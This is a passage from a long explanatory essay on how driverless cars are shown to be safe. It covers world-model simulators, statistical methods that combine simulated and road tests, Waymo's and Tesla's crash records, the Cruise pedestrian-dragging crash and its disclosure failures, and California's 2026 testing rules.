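The simulators above calculate where vehicles are. Several companies now build world models for driving, which generate what the car's sensors would record. The policy chooses an action based on the generated images, and the world model then generates the images that would follow from that action. *ZYT-World* (2026) explains that scoring a policy against fixed recordings misses how small errors build up when each action changes what the car sees next. These models take a lot of computing. ZYT-World produces four frames a second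 for seven cameras on two graphics processors, so testers have to run many copies to cover more miles than a car could drive in the same time.

Waymo (2026) makes the most ambitious claims, about its Waymo World Model. The company adapted Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Most developers train driving simulators only on their own road recordings, but Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo says its model can therefore create scenes its cars have never encountered, and shows examples with a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street. Engineers can also replay a real drive and simulate what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of giving way.

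This partly answers the objection about missing dangers, because a simulator that can generate an elephant can test whether the car would hit one. But importance sampling also needs P(x), the probability of meeting an elephant on a real road, which can't be learned from generating one. A guess of nearly zero is good enough for elephants, but a wrong guess for low sun, roadworks or furniture falling off a truck could change the estimated crash rate considerably. The announcement does not compare the model's predictions with what happened to Waymo's cars on the road.

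Replaying a traffic encounter in simulation with a different action by the car also requires predicting how other people would have reacted. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo described simulating what would have happened if its test drivers had not taken over. It cautioned that such simulations predict what could have happened, not exactly what would have. More realistic images don't remove that uncertainty, because they don't show what the other driver would have done.

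Waymo's rivals have published slightly more about results, but little of it comes from real roads. In December 2025 the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International reported a claim by the British company Wayve that, in early studies of its GAIA-3 model, simulated tests closely matched real driving. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that a driving policy had fewer collisions after training in the world model, but it measured this on 1,000 simulated scenes. *X-World 1.6* (2026) reports that the company's road testers noticed better driving after such training, but it gives no measurements from the road. These results suggest that world models help engineers find and fix faults, but they don't show that engineers can use one to estimate a crash rate.

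### Combining simulated and road tests

Testers don't have to choose between trusting a simulator and ignoring it. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a small number of road tests to keep the estimate honest and a large number of simulated ones to make it more precise. They take n scenarios from the road, run the same scenarios in a simulator, and then run k more in the simulator alone. With F for a road result and G for a simulated one, their estimate is

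average F + β × (average G over the k extra scenarios − average G over the n paired ones)

If the road scenarios happen to be easier than usual, the simulator will score the car better on them than on the extra scenarios, and the term in brackets corrects for this luck. The factor β sets the size of the correction according to how closely the simulator's scores have matched the road results so far. A poor simulator leads to a small β, so it neither harms nor helps the estimate much.

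If ρ is the correlation between simulated and road results, the best choice of β multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)

For example, with 100 road scenarios, 900 extra simulated ones and a correlation of 0.9, the estimate is as precise as one from about 370 road scenarios alone. With a correlation of 0.7, even unlimited simulation would only halve the number of road tests needed.

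The method works best for quantities that every run provides, such as how many seconds from a collision the car came. It offers little help with crashes, because a few hundred road tests would probably include none, so testers couldn't tell whether the simulator predicts them. Luo and colleagues say that measuring rare, extreme outcomes is critical, but they do not address it.

Near misses are more common than crashes, and *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) uses them to show how testers might check a simulator. In its worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones. The testers then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and find a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a standard error under 0.1 percentage points. But the 500 road scenarios are compatible with any true near-miss rate on the road from about 1.8%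 to 5%. More simulations can't narrow that range, and halving its width would take 2,000 road scenarios.

So part of RAND's problem returns when testers try to prove the simulator accurate, but they can then reuse the simulator. Without it, each new version of the software might need its own months of driving. Once the simulator has matched road results for several versions, engineers could test the next one in days and drive fewer road miles to check that the simulator still matches. A company whose cars already carry passengers would collect those miles anyway.

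*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company used simulated deployments to estimate how often cars running new software would collide. It says that neither simulation alone nor driving alone provides enough information to decide that a car is ready.

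## Road driving by Waymo and Tesla

Waymo and Tesla paid for road experience in different ways. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, hired trained operators to sit behind the wheel of its test cars and take over when something looked wrong. Tesla sold driving software to its customers, who have to supervise it, and collected data as they drove. Both companies now carry passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel, so we can compare how much driving each needed before doing so.

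### Waymo's miles

Waymo measures its experience in rider-only miles, which its cars drive on public roads with no human driver or safety operator in the vehicle. It made its first driverless trip on a public road in Austin in 2015. It opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo reached its first million rider-only miles in January 2023, according to its *First Million Rider-Only Miles*, and the total has grown quickly since then.

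| Date | Rider-only miles |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1 million |
| June 2024 | 22 million |
| December 2024 | about 50 million |
| September 2025 | 127 million |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million |
| March 2026 | over 220 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million |

Waymo took more than seven years from its first driverless trip to complete its first million driverless miles, and six months to complete the latest 100 million. The June 2026 total covers only five metropolitan areas, so Waymo's full total is somewhat higher.

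Distance alone can't explain the slow start. Waymo had driven just over 20 million miles by 2020, nearly all of them with an operator on board. Waymo (2026) reports that its fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover that distance in five weeks. The operators' wages weren't a great obstacle either. Assuming the cars averaged 25 miles an hour and wages were $50 an hour, the operators spent about 800,000 hours in the cars and earned about $40 million over eleven years. The cars, sensors and engineers must have cost far more.

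Waymo presumably spent most of those years improving its software and sensors between drives. It has never published a breakdown of that time, so its history doesn't show how long a company with today's methods would need.

By early 2023, Waymo had driven tens of billions of miles in simulation and tens of millions on real roads, or roughly a thousand simulated miles for every real one.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

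Waymo reports that, through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The table gives the approximate numbers of crashes behind these percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
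| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three crashes are few enough for luck to matter. The 95% confidence interval for the true average is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the real reduction in serious crashes could be as low as 85% or as high as 99%. But the reported reduction has been steady, at 92% over 170 million miles in Waymo's March update and 94% over 220 million in its June update. Waymo (2026) and the later updates count every crash regardless of fault.

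To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers use police crash records and mileage data from the counties where its cars operate, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Because crash rates vary between neighbourhoods, they give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves, so a collision between two human-driven cars adds two to the human total, while a collision between a Waymo and another car adds one to Waymo's. Nationally, this raises the human rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles. It is the right choice because each driver in a two-car collision has had a crash.

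Waymo's correction for unreported crashes is more debatable. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to make up for them. Without the correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look a little better than they are. It also can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

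The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, as well as old cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re addressed the objection about old cars in a study that compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. The study doesn't separate sober drivers from the rest, and nobody seems to know how many miles drunk drivers cover.

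The IIHS study is an outside check on the analysis, though it depends on Waymo for the mileage and the crash reports. Its researchers took crash reports that several companies filed between 2021 and 2024, removed duplicates and other records that didn't belong, and kept the 22% of the remaining 736 crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

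The results by city agree less well. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, where Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes, although on a small sample. The two analyses count different crashes over different periods, and only Waymo limits its city figures to injury crashes. The choice of benchmark matters too, because most of the variation in Waymo's percentages comes from the human crash rate. That benchmark ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's cars have between 0.5 and 0.9 in every city it reports.

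IIHS concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but doubts that the current reporting system could monitor a much larger fleet. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. Quartz reports that critics also object that Waymo drives only on streets it has already mapped and that most studies of its safety come from the company or its partners.

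### Too few deaths to compare

Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a difference to be statistically significant. It has only just driven the 275 million miles that RAND's simplest test requires if nobody dies, and human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance.

By the same reasoning, the required distance rises to 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach the first distance in the spring of 2027 and the second near the end of that year. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its record would include the death of a speeding driver who hit one of its cars.

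Waymo also combines the miles driven by every software version it has used. The total shows whether its service has made the roads safer so far, but it is weaker evidence about the version on the road today. A version that ran for one month would cover about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have three or four serious-injury crashes over that distance, too few for a useful comparison. They would have about 64 crashes with any injury, and Waymo's cars would have about 11 at their usual rate. So Waymo could notice within a month if a new version caused twice as many injuries, but not if it caused somewhat more deaths.

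Waymo relies on checks before it releases a new version. It writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. After release, it uses the crash record to test whether that argument was sound.

### What the test operators prevented

The best evidence of why Waymo needed the operators comes from its tests around Phoenix. Its cars drove 6.1 million miles there with an operator at the wheel in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* lists every contact, however slight, with another vehicle or person during this driving, and those the operators probably prevented.

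Waymo identified the prevented contacts by simulating what the car would have done after each takeover. If the car's simulated path crossed the recorded path of another road user, a second model predicted how that person would have braked or swerved. In more than 99.9% of cases, there would have been no contact without the takeover. The operators were cautious, and few of them took over for safety reasons.

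In the remaining cases, Waymo concluded that the operators had prevented 27 contacts and made two others milder. There were 20 actual contacts, so the cars would have had 47 without anyone at the wheel. The operators prevented 57% of these, and prevented or softened 62%. None of the 47 would have been likely to cause a severe injury. In the eight worst, an airbag deployed or would have. Five of those eight happened only in simulation because an operator had stepped in.

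Most of the contacts that the operators prevented began with somebody else's mistake. In four of them, a Waymo car slowed to turn right and the driver behind tried to overtake on the right. An engineer could have imagined this without road trials, but might not have guessed that it would account for nearly a seventh of the prevented contacts. Once Waymo has added one such manoeuvre from a Phoenix street to its test scenarios, a computer can repeat it thousands of times.

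The operators therefore kept the public safe while the software was still making mistakes, and they marked the moments worth simulating. A better simulator could let engineers remove more of those mistakes before a car reached the road, leaving fewer for the operators to catch. But simulation alone could not have shown engineers which mistakes other people in Phoenix would make.

Waymo said that 6.1 million miles of driving was enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor contacts, but not to draw meaningful conclusions about severe crashes. It used simulation and staged tests on closed tracks to study those.

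### Failures that appeared in service

Waymo kept discovering problems after it removed the operators. The most serious recent one has been with roadworks on freeways, as *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) describes. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles and restored the rides in late July.

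The repair lasted a little over three months. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zone. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

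Roadworks were a foreseeable danger, since Waymo's announcement of its first million miles had already described its cars getting around construction zones on city streets. Freeway closures were evidently too different for that experience to carry over, and Waymo says it still has too few freeway miles to compare its crash rate there with that of human drivers. The engineers who released the July repair must have thought it was good enough, and they learned otherwise only when cars encountered more closures.

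The three cars in the same closure also show a danger that RAND's formulas leave out by treating every mile as a separate test. One human driver misreading a row of cones doesn't make the next driver more likely to misread it, but a fleet running the same software can repeat the same mistake within minutes.

Floods caused another recall. In May 2026 floodwater swept a Waymo car off a road in San Antonio, a few months after the company began serving a limited number of riders there. KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo said it had fixed the problem by October. Waymo's world model can generate a flooded street, but that helps only if the simulated water produces the same sensor readings as real floodwater and the simulator correctly models how deep the water must be before the car floats.

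Two earlier failures came from situations that a small test fleet would rarely meet. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded Waymo cars passing buses that had stopped for children, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars stationary at dark traffic lights. The cars could handle a single dark light, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that remote staff fell behind. Testing one car would not have revealed this problem, but simulating the whole fleet during a power cut might have.

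Fault is harder to judge in the January 2026 collision in Santa Monica, where a Waymo struck a child near a school and caused minor injuries. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* reports Waymo's claim that its car braked sooner than a human driver probably would have. If so, the collision shows only that some children run out too late for any driver to stop. But the claim depends on a prediction of what a person would have done.

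These cases suggest that faster research would save time on repairing faults but not on discovering them. Waymo took about ten weeks to release a first repair for freeway roadworks and up to five months for floods. Much of that time is analysis and programming, which capable AI might shorten to days. Discovering the fault, and later that the repair had failed, depended on how many closures and floods the cars encountered. A large fleet encounters them quickly, but with passengers on board.

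### New cities

If driving skill carries over from one city to the next, a company should be able to open each new city faster than the last. Waymo's recent launches have been quick. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon start driverless trips in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, at first only for employees. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that public rides began in three of the four on 2 September. In those three cities, Waymo therefore went from its first driverless trips to its first public riders in less than eight weeks. In Phoenix, Waymo had driverless cars on the road in 2019 but did not open the driverless service to the public until 2020.

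Opening the service to everyone takes longer. In Dallas and Houston, people on a waiting list could ride from February 2026, and the general public could ride from August. By then, nearly 150,000 people had ridden in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston.

Waymo hasn't skipped the earlier stages either. When it announced plans for Germany, it said it would begin by mapping Munich's streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). In July 2026 it was also driving a new type of vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist present, although the same generation of its driving system was already in service.

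Opening cities faster is by itself weak evidence that experience carries over, because a company can also speed up when it has more cars and staff, faces a new competitor, or chooses easier places. Kara Kockelman, an engineer at the University of Texas, told KEDT that Texas's permissive rules attracted both Waymo and Tesla, and that mild weather may have helped.

The crash rates are more convincing. In Atlanta, one of its newer cities, Waymo's cars had 0.81 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, compared with 0.86 in Los Angeles and 0.56 in Phoenix. The June 2026 update, which covered only the first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, showed 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. Waymo didn't have to relearn from scratch how to drive among other people. But its experience in Phoenix did not prepare it for things that Phoenix rarely or never has, such as San Antonio's floods.

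### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla's customers supervise a system called Full Self-Driving (FSD). It steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The cars send driving data to Tesla, which uses it to improve the software and track safety across the fleet. Tesla doesn't have to pay anyone to supervise these cars, since the owners do it themselves and have bought both the car and the software.

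No paid test programme could match the distance Tesla's customers have driven with FSD. They had driven 16.7 billion miles by October 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, which relays Tesla's safety report. They drove 9.48 billion of those miles in North America in the latest twelve months, about 45 times as far as Waymo's fleet drives in a year at its current pace.

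Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data. In April, Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026) quoted Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI software, as saying that customers would pass that total within weeks. Tesla could have released unsupervised cars everywhere that summer if miles had been the only obstacle.

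The supervised miles look very safe. Tesla counts one major collision, meaning one in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, for every 6 million miles with FSD. It estimates that the average American driver has one every 660,000 miles, which makes FSD nine times safer. Part of that difference comes from the cars, because people driving Teslas by hand with the usual safety features on go 2 million miles between major collisions. FSD is three times safer than they are.

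Even that comparison is between a person alone and a person with software. It doesn't show how safely the software would drive by itself, because the driver corrects its mistakes. Let S be the average distance between major collisions with a driver watching, and c the share of the software's dangerous mistakes that the driver catches in time. If every collision began with such a mistake, the distance without a driver would be

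U = S × (1 − c)

With S at 6 million miles, U is 3 million if drivers catch half the software's mistakes, 600,000 if they catch 90% and 60,000 if they catch 99%. The software alone would match Tesla's estimate for the average American driver only if supervisors caught no more than 89%. The formula underestimates U, since many collisions are other people's fault and would happen at the same rate without a supervisor. But it shows why more supervised miles don't settle how safe the software is on its own, since they make S more precise but don't measure c.

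Tesla could estimate c the way Waymo did in Phoenix, by simulating what would have happened after each takeover. Tesla drivers are less suitable for this than trained operators, because they take over for many different reasons and pay varying amounts of attention. The other way to estimate c is to remove the driver from a few cars and count the crashes.

When Tesla started its taxi service in 2025, crowd-sourced data indicated that the public version of FSD needed a critical intervention from the driver about every 340 miles, Fortune (2025) reported. Most of those situations would not have led to a crash even without the intervention, and the software has improved since, but nobody could have removed the driver from a car with that record without much more evidence.

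### Tesla's driverless cars

Tesla introduced its taxi service in stages. The service started in Austin in mid-2025 with an employee in each car, and on 22 January 2026 it began running cars without one. It had only 42 taxis registered in Texas in May, but more than 1,500 by November.

Tesla's driverless mileage started slowly and then grew fast. The company claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles in July (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and 1 million in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). By 18 October the total was 3.1 million, two thirds of it in Austin. In early December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but that figure may include miles with an employee on board (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

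In its October safety report, Tesla claimed that its driverless taxis had injured nobody over 3.1 million miles, and estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. That estimate seems reasonable, because it works out at 2.9 per million miles, and Waymo's human benchmark for Austin is 3.25. But Tesla counts an injury only if its taxi made the first contact, as Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* explains. Its total of zero therefore leaves out a crash that Waymo would have counted, in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stationary taxi and someone went to hospital.

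*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 taxi crashes up to September in the company's reports to NHTSA. No employee was in the car in 24 of these crashes. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles, or about 80,000 miles per reported crash. In one driverless crash, in Dallas, a taxi hit a pothole at about 29 miles an hour, and a passenger later said they had sought medical care (The Machine Record, *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*).

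For comparison, Waymo had 20 contacts in its first million rider-only miles, or one per 50,000 miles. This doesn't show that Tesla's cars are safer than Waymo's were, because the two companies' contacts were reported differently. Waymo listed every contact, including a plastic sign that the wind blew into one of its cars, while NHTSA relaxed its reporting rules for minor damage in 2025. But the comparison suggests that Tesla's early driverless record is not obviously disastrous.

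Most of the crashes were minor. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* gives a median speed of 1 mile an hour before impact and reports that none of the 43 crashes happened on a highway. The low speeds undermine a comparison with human drivers that Fortune (2026) reported in February. The website Electrek had calculated one taxi crash per 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate that Tesla gives for human drivers. Tesla's human figure counts only collisions with a sudden change in speed of at least 8 km/h, and many of the taxis' collisions were gentler than that.

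Because the speeds were low, the crashes did little harm, but Tesla's driverless record also shows little about faster roads. Even if we add the Dallas passenger and the crash with the SUV, two injury crashes in 3.1 million miles would be far fewer than nine. That is decent evidence that the service is safer than average human driving, as long as it stays on the same slow streets with the same human help.

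How much remote help the cars get is unclear. A remote operator was driving the Tesla in five of the 43 crashes, usually because the taxi had stopped and could not continue on its own. One operator steered a car into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* notes that Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote operators take control. Waymo told a US senator that its remote staff only advise the car, which can reject their advice. Waymo has a tool for moving a blocked car at up to 2 miles an hour, but said it had used the tool only in training.

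NHTSA is also looking into reports that Tesla's taxis exceeded speed limits near schools, though TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* says that none of these incidents led to a collision.

Elluswamy's account in April helps to explain why Tesla didn't release thousands of cars at once. The company was still working on rare safety problems and more ordinary ones, such as taxis that got stuck, blocked junctions or dropped people in slightly the wrong place. A customer supervising the car rarely discovers that it would block a junction for ten minutes, because the customer takes over within seconds. Tesla was also expanding its own test fleet across the country, despite having billions of miles of customer driving. In August 2026 it still had a safety monitor in at least one Cybercab, its new two-seat taxi.

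### The case for each route

Supporters of Waymo's approach can point to the only driverless record long enough to show large reductions in serious injuries. Waymo's trained operators supplied evidence about the software's mistakes, and the company removed the operators gradually enough that the first million rider-only miles passed without a reported injury. Waymo now provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Passengers now pay for part of the driving that improves the next version, and each new city adds miles that Waymo would once have had to pay for itself.

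Tesla's advantage is the number of miles its customers drive. A situation that arises once in 100 million miles would come up about 95 times a year in its supervised cars in North America and about twice a year in Waymo's. If Tesla can find those situations in its data, its engineers can train the software on them before any driverless car meets one. Tesla may also have saved years of paid testing. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo logged more than 13 million test miles in California before it got its commercial driverless permit, while Tesla had logged 562 there since 2016.

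Tesla covered its first million driverless miles in a little over seven months, while Waymo took more than seven years. The supervised miles probably explain some of the difference, but Tesla also started a decade later, with better chips and learning methods, and after a competitor had shown that driverless taxis could work. Its cars also drove slowly and had remote operators who could take over the driving.

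Billions of supervised miles therefore removed much of the need to hire people to collect data, but Tesla still had to test the cars without drivers to learn what happens when nobody is there to correct them. It ran a few with employees inside, then a few without, and then more. On slow city streets, it took about a year and a half to go from the first taxis with employees on board to a fleet of 1,500 in Texas. Neither company has yet shown how long this takes on freeways. Tesla's driverless taxis don't use freeways, so they have no reported crashes there, and Waymo has had to stop its freeway driving twice.

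## Cruise's suspension and the trials regulators require

California has restricted where Waymo may drive but has let it keep operating. The state was harsher with Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian and dragged her along the street. Three weeks later, the state suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's driverless taxi service never recovered.

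Most of the public evidence about the crash comes from two reports that Cruise paid for, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, pieces together a timeline from both reports and advises readers to assume that they show Cruise as favourably as possible. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted.

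### The crash

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a woman started to cross on the far side of the junction, against her signal. The Cruise software predicted that she would be out of the car's lane by the time it arrived, so the car kept accelerating. She did leave the lane in time, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan.

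| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman cross, but it does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, then detects her only now and then |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer |
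| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 8.8 | The car stops again, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Exponent found that the car could have avoided the woman completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane. A human driver could not have reacted that fast, though Exponent acknowledges that some drivers would have braked or swerved in this kind of situation. The software triggered both braking and swerving, but only a quarter of a second before the impact. It had not predicted that she might come back into the car's lane, and Exponent lists this failure as a contributing factor.

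The second set of errors came after the impact. Carrier Management (2024) reports Exponent's findings that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car was. She was so close that the car's own body hid much of her from its lidar, though a side camera showed her legs throughout. The software classified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull out of traffic to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stop where it is less likely to cause another crash. It stopped early only because her body made a front wheel spin, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

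Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The car pulled over as Cruise had designed it to, but the design didn't account for a person underneath. Koopman suspects that Cruise wanted its cars to clear the road quickly after months of criticism for blocking traffic. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for remote staff's approval or by keeping a safety driver on board.

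In November Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and replaced it with a version that kept a car stationary after a collision like this one. Cruise estimated in its recall notice that, without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

### Disclosure and the end of Cruise's taxis

Cruise's contractors saw and heard the woman's injuries almost at once, but the company first classified the crash as a minor collision. By the time its managers met regulators the next day, more than 100 people at Cruise knew that the car had dragged her. At the meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the managers apparently tried to show the full video over a poor internet connection, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA and showed journalists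 a clip that ended at the impact, although city officials saw the whole video.

The DMV received the full video in mid-October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the DMV's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at the first meeting. Koopman thinks this failure, more than the crash, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to stop. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

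General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the business since 2016. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, so the crash may only have hastened a decision the company would have made anyway. Still, safety drivers' wages would have been a small part of the $10 billion, and Koopman believes Cruise removed the drivers too early.

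Only part of this delay came from the difficulty of learning about the car. Cruise had a software fix within weeks, but it could not repair its relationship with regulators as quickly, and faster research would not have helped with that.

### Whether a simulator could have found the fault

Cruise probably did not simulate this exact sequence before it happened. Its staff later used the phrases "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car could have kept track of the woman. Engineers who thought the sequence unrealistic would have been unlikely to include it in a test set. A simulator that generates its own traffic would also miss it if the simulated drivers never hit pedestrians, or if each run ended at the first collision. In both cases, the danger is missing from the model, a problem discussed above.

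The fault was much simpler than the crash. A Cruise car could hit somebody and drive on without detecting where that person was. Engineers could have found this just by asking what the car would do with a person underneath it, however the person got there. They could then have put a dummy under a car on a closed track, or simulated what the sensors would detect. The simulation would have needed a good model of the car's blind spots, but it would not have had to include the Nissan's part in the crash.

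So simulation could probably have revealed the fault if somebody had thought to include a trapped pedestrian. AI might help by proposing and simulating thousands of strange situations, without anyone having to decide in advance which were too absurd to test. Koopman similarly warns human engineers not to let opinions about what is reasonable override methodical safety work.

Road trials would have taken a long time to produce the crash. At the rate Cruise estimated for such crashes, RAND's hundred cars would take between five months and four and a half years to drive the average distance between them. A fleet the size of Waymo's would take between two and a half weeks and six months, but passengers and pedestrians would bear the risk. After the crash, engineers could replay it any number of times with different speeds and positions, and test every later version of the software against it.

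### California's minimum mileage

California rewrote its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out three stages. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each of the two testing stages requires 50,000 miles for cars or 500,000 for heavy trucks, so the totals before commercial deployment are 100,000 and one million. Truck makers can drive most of those miles in other states, but at least 200,000 must be in California, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

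A large company could meet the mileage requirement for cars quickly. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would cover 100,000 miles in 40 hours, and Waymo's fleet covers that distance in about four hours. Twenty trucks averaging 50 miles an hour for 20 hours a day would need 50 days to drive a million miles, while a start-up running five trucks at the same speed for ten hours a day would need 400. These times exclude the DMV's reviews between stages.

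A company must also do more driving to change certain terms of its permit. According to Covington, seven kinds of change require this, ranging from the level of automation to the days on which the vehicles operate. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 25,000 miles for cars and 250,000 for heavy trucks to change a deployment permit. The company can use simulation to support its case, but simulated miles don't count towards these totals.

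The 100,000-mile minimum is far too low to prove that a car is safe. RAND's simplest test for deaths takes 275 million miles, 2,750 times as many. A car that crashed five times as often as human drivers would still have about a 39% chance of driving 100,000 miles without a crash serious enough to report. The requirement would expose only very bad cars, such as one running Autoware, which would crash about 150 times in the first 50,000 miles at the rate estimated in the simulated Mcity.

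The DMV examines crashes, hard braking and system failures as well as distance. It no longer asks how often test drivers switched the system off because, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, these counts included routine and precautionary interventions and revealed little about safety. This agrees with Waymo's experience in Phoenix, where hardly any takeovers prevented a contact.

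### Safety cases

California also requires a safety case, a structured argument like those Waymo already writes for its own releases. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the case must show that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. A company can break this claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence. For example, it might claim that the car will stay still whenever somebody could be underneath it, and support this with simulated collisions, track tests with a dummy and a review of the program.

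A safety case lets a reviewer challenge a particular step. If a company shows that its car always pulls over after a collision, the reviewer can ask what happens to a pedestrian trapped underneath. But someone has to think of that question, and a long, tidy safety case can still be wrong. California tries to address this by requiring companies to describe how their testing covers both known and unknown dangerous scenarios. It may also bring in outside experts.

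The DMV decides whether the argument is good enough. Covington notes that the regulations never define "unreasonable risk", and the DMV says it deliberately did not impose a single safety standard because several recognized approaches exist. Each company must instead explain the standards and methods it chose. It can therefore use new kinds of evidence, including better simulators, but it doesn't know how much evidence the DMV will want.

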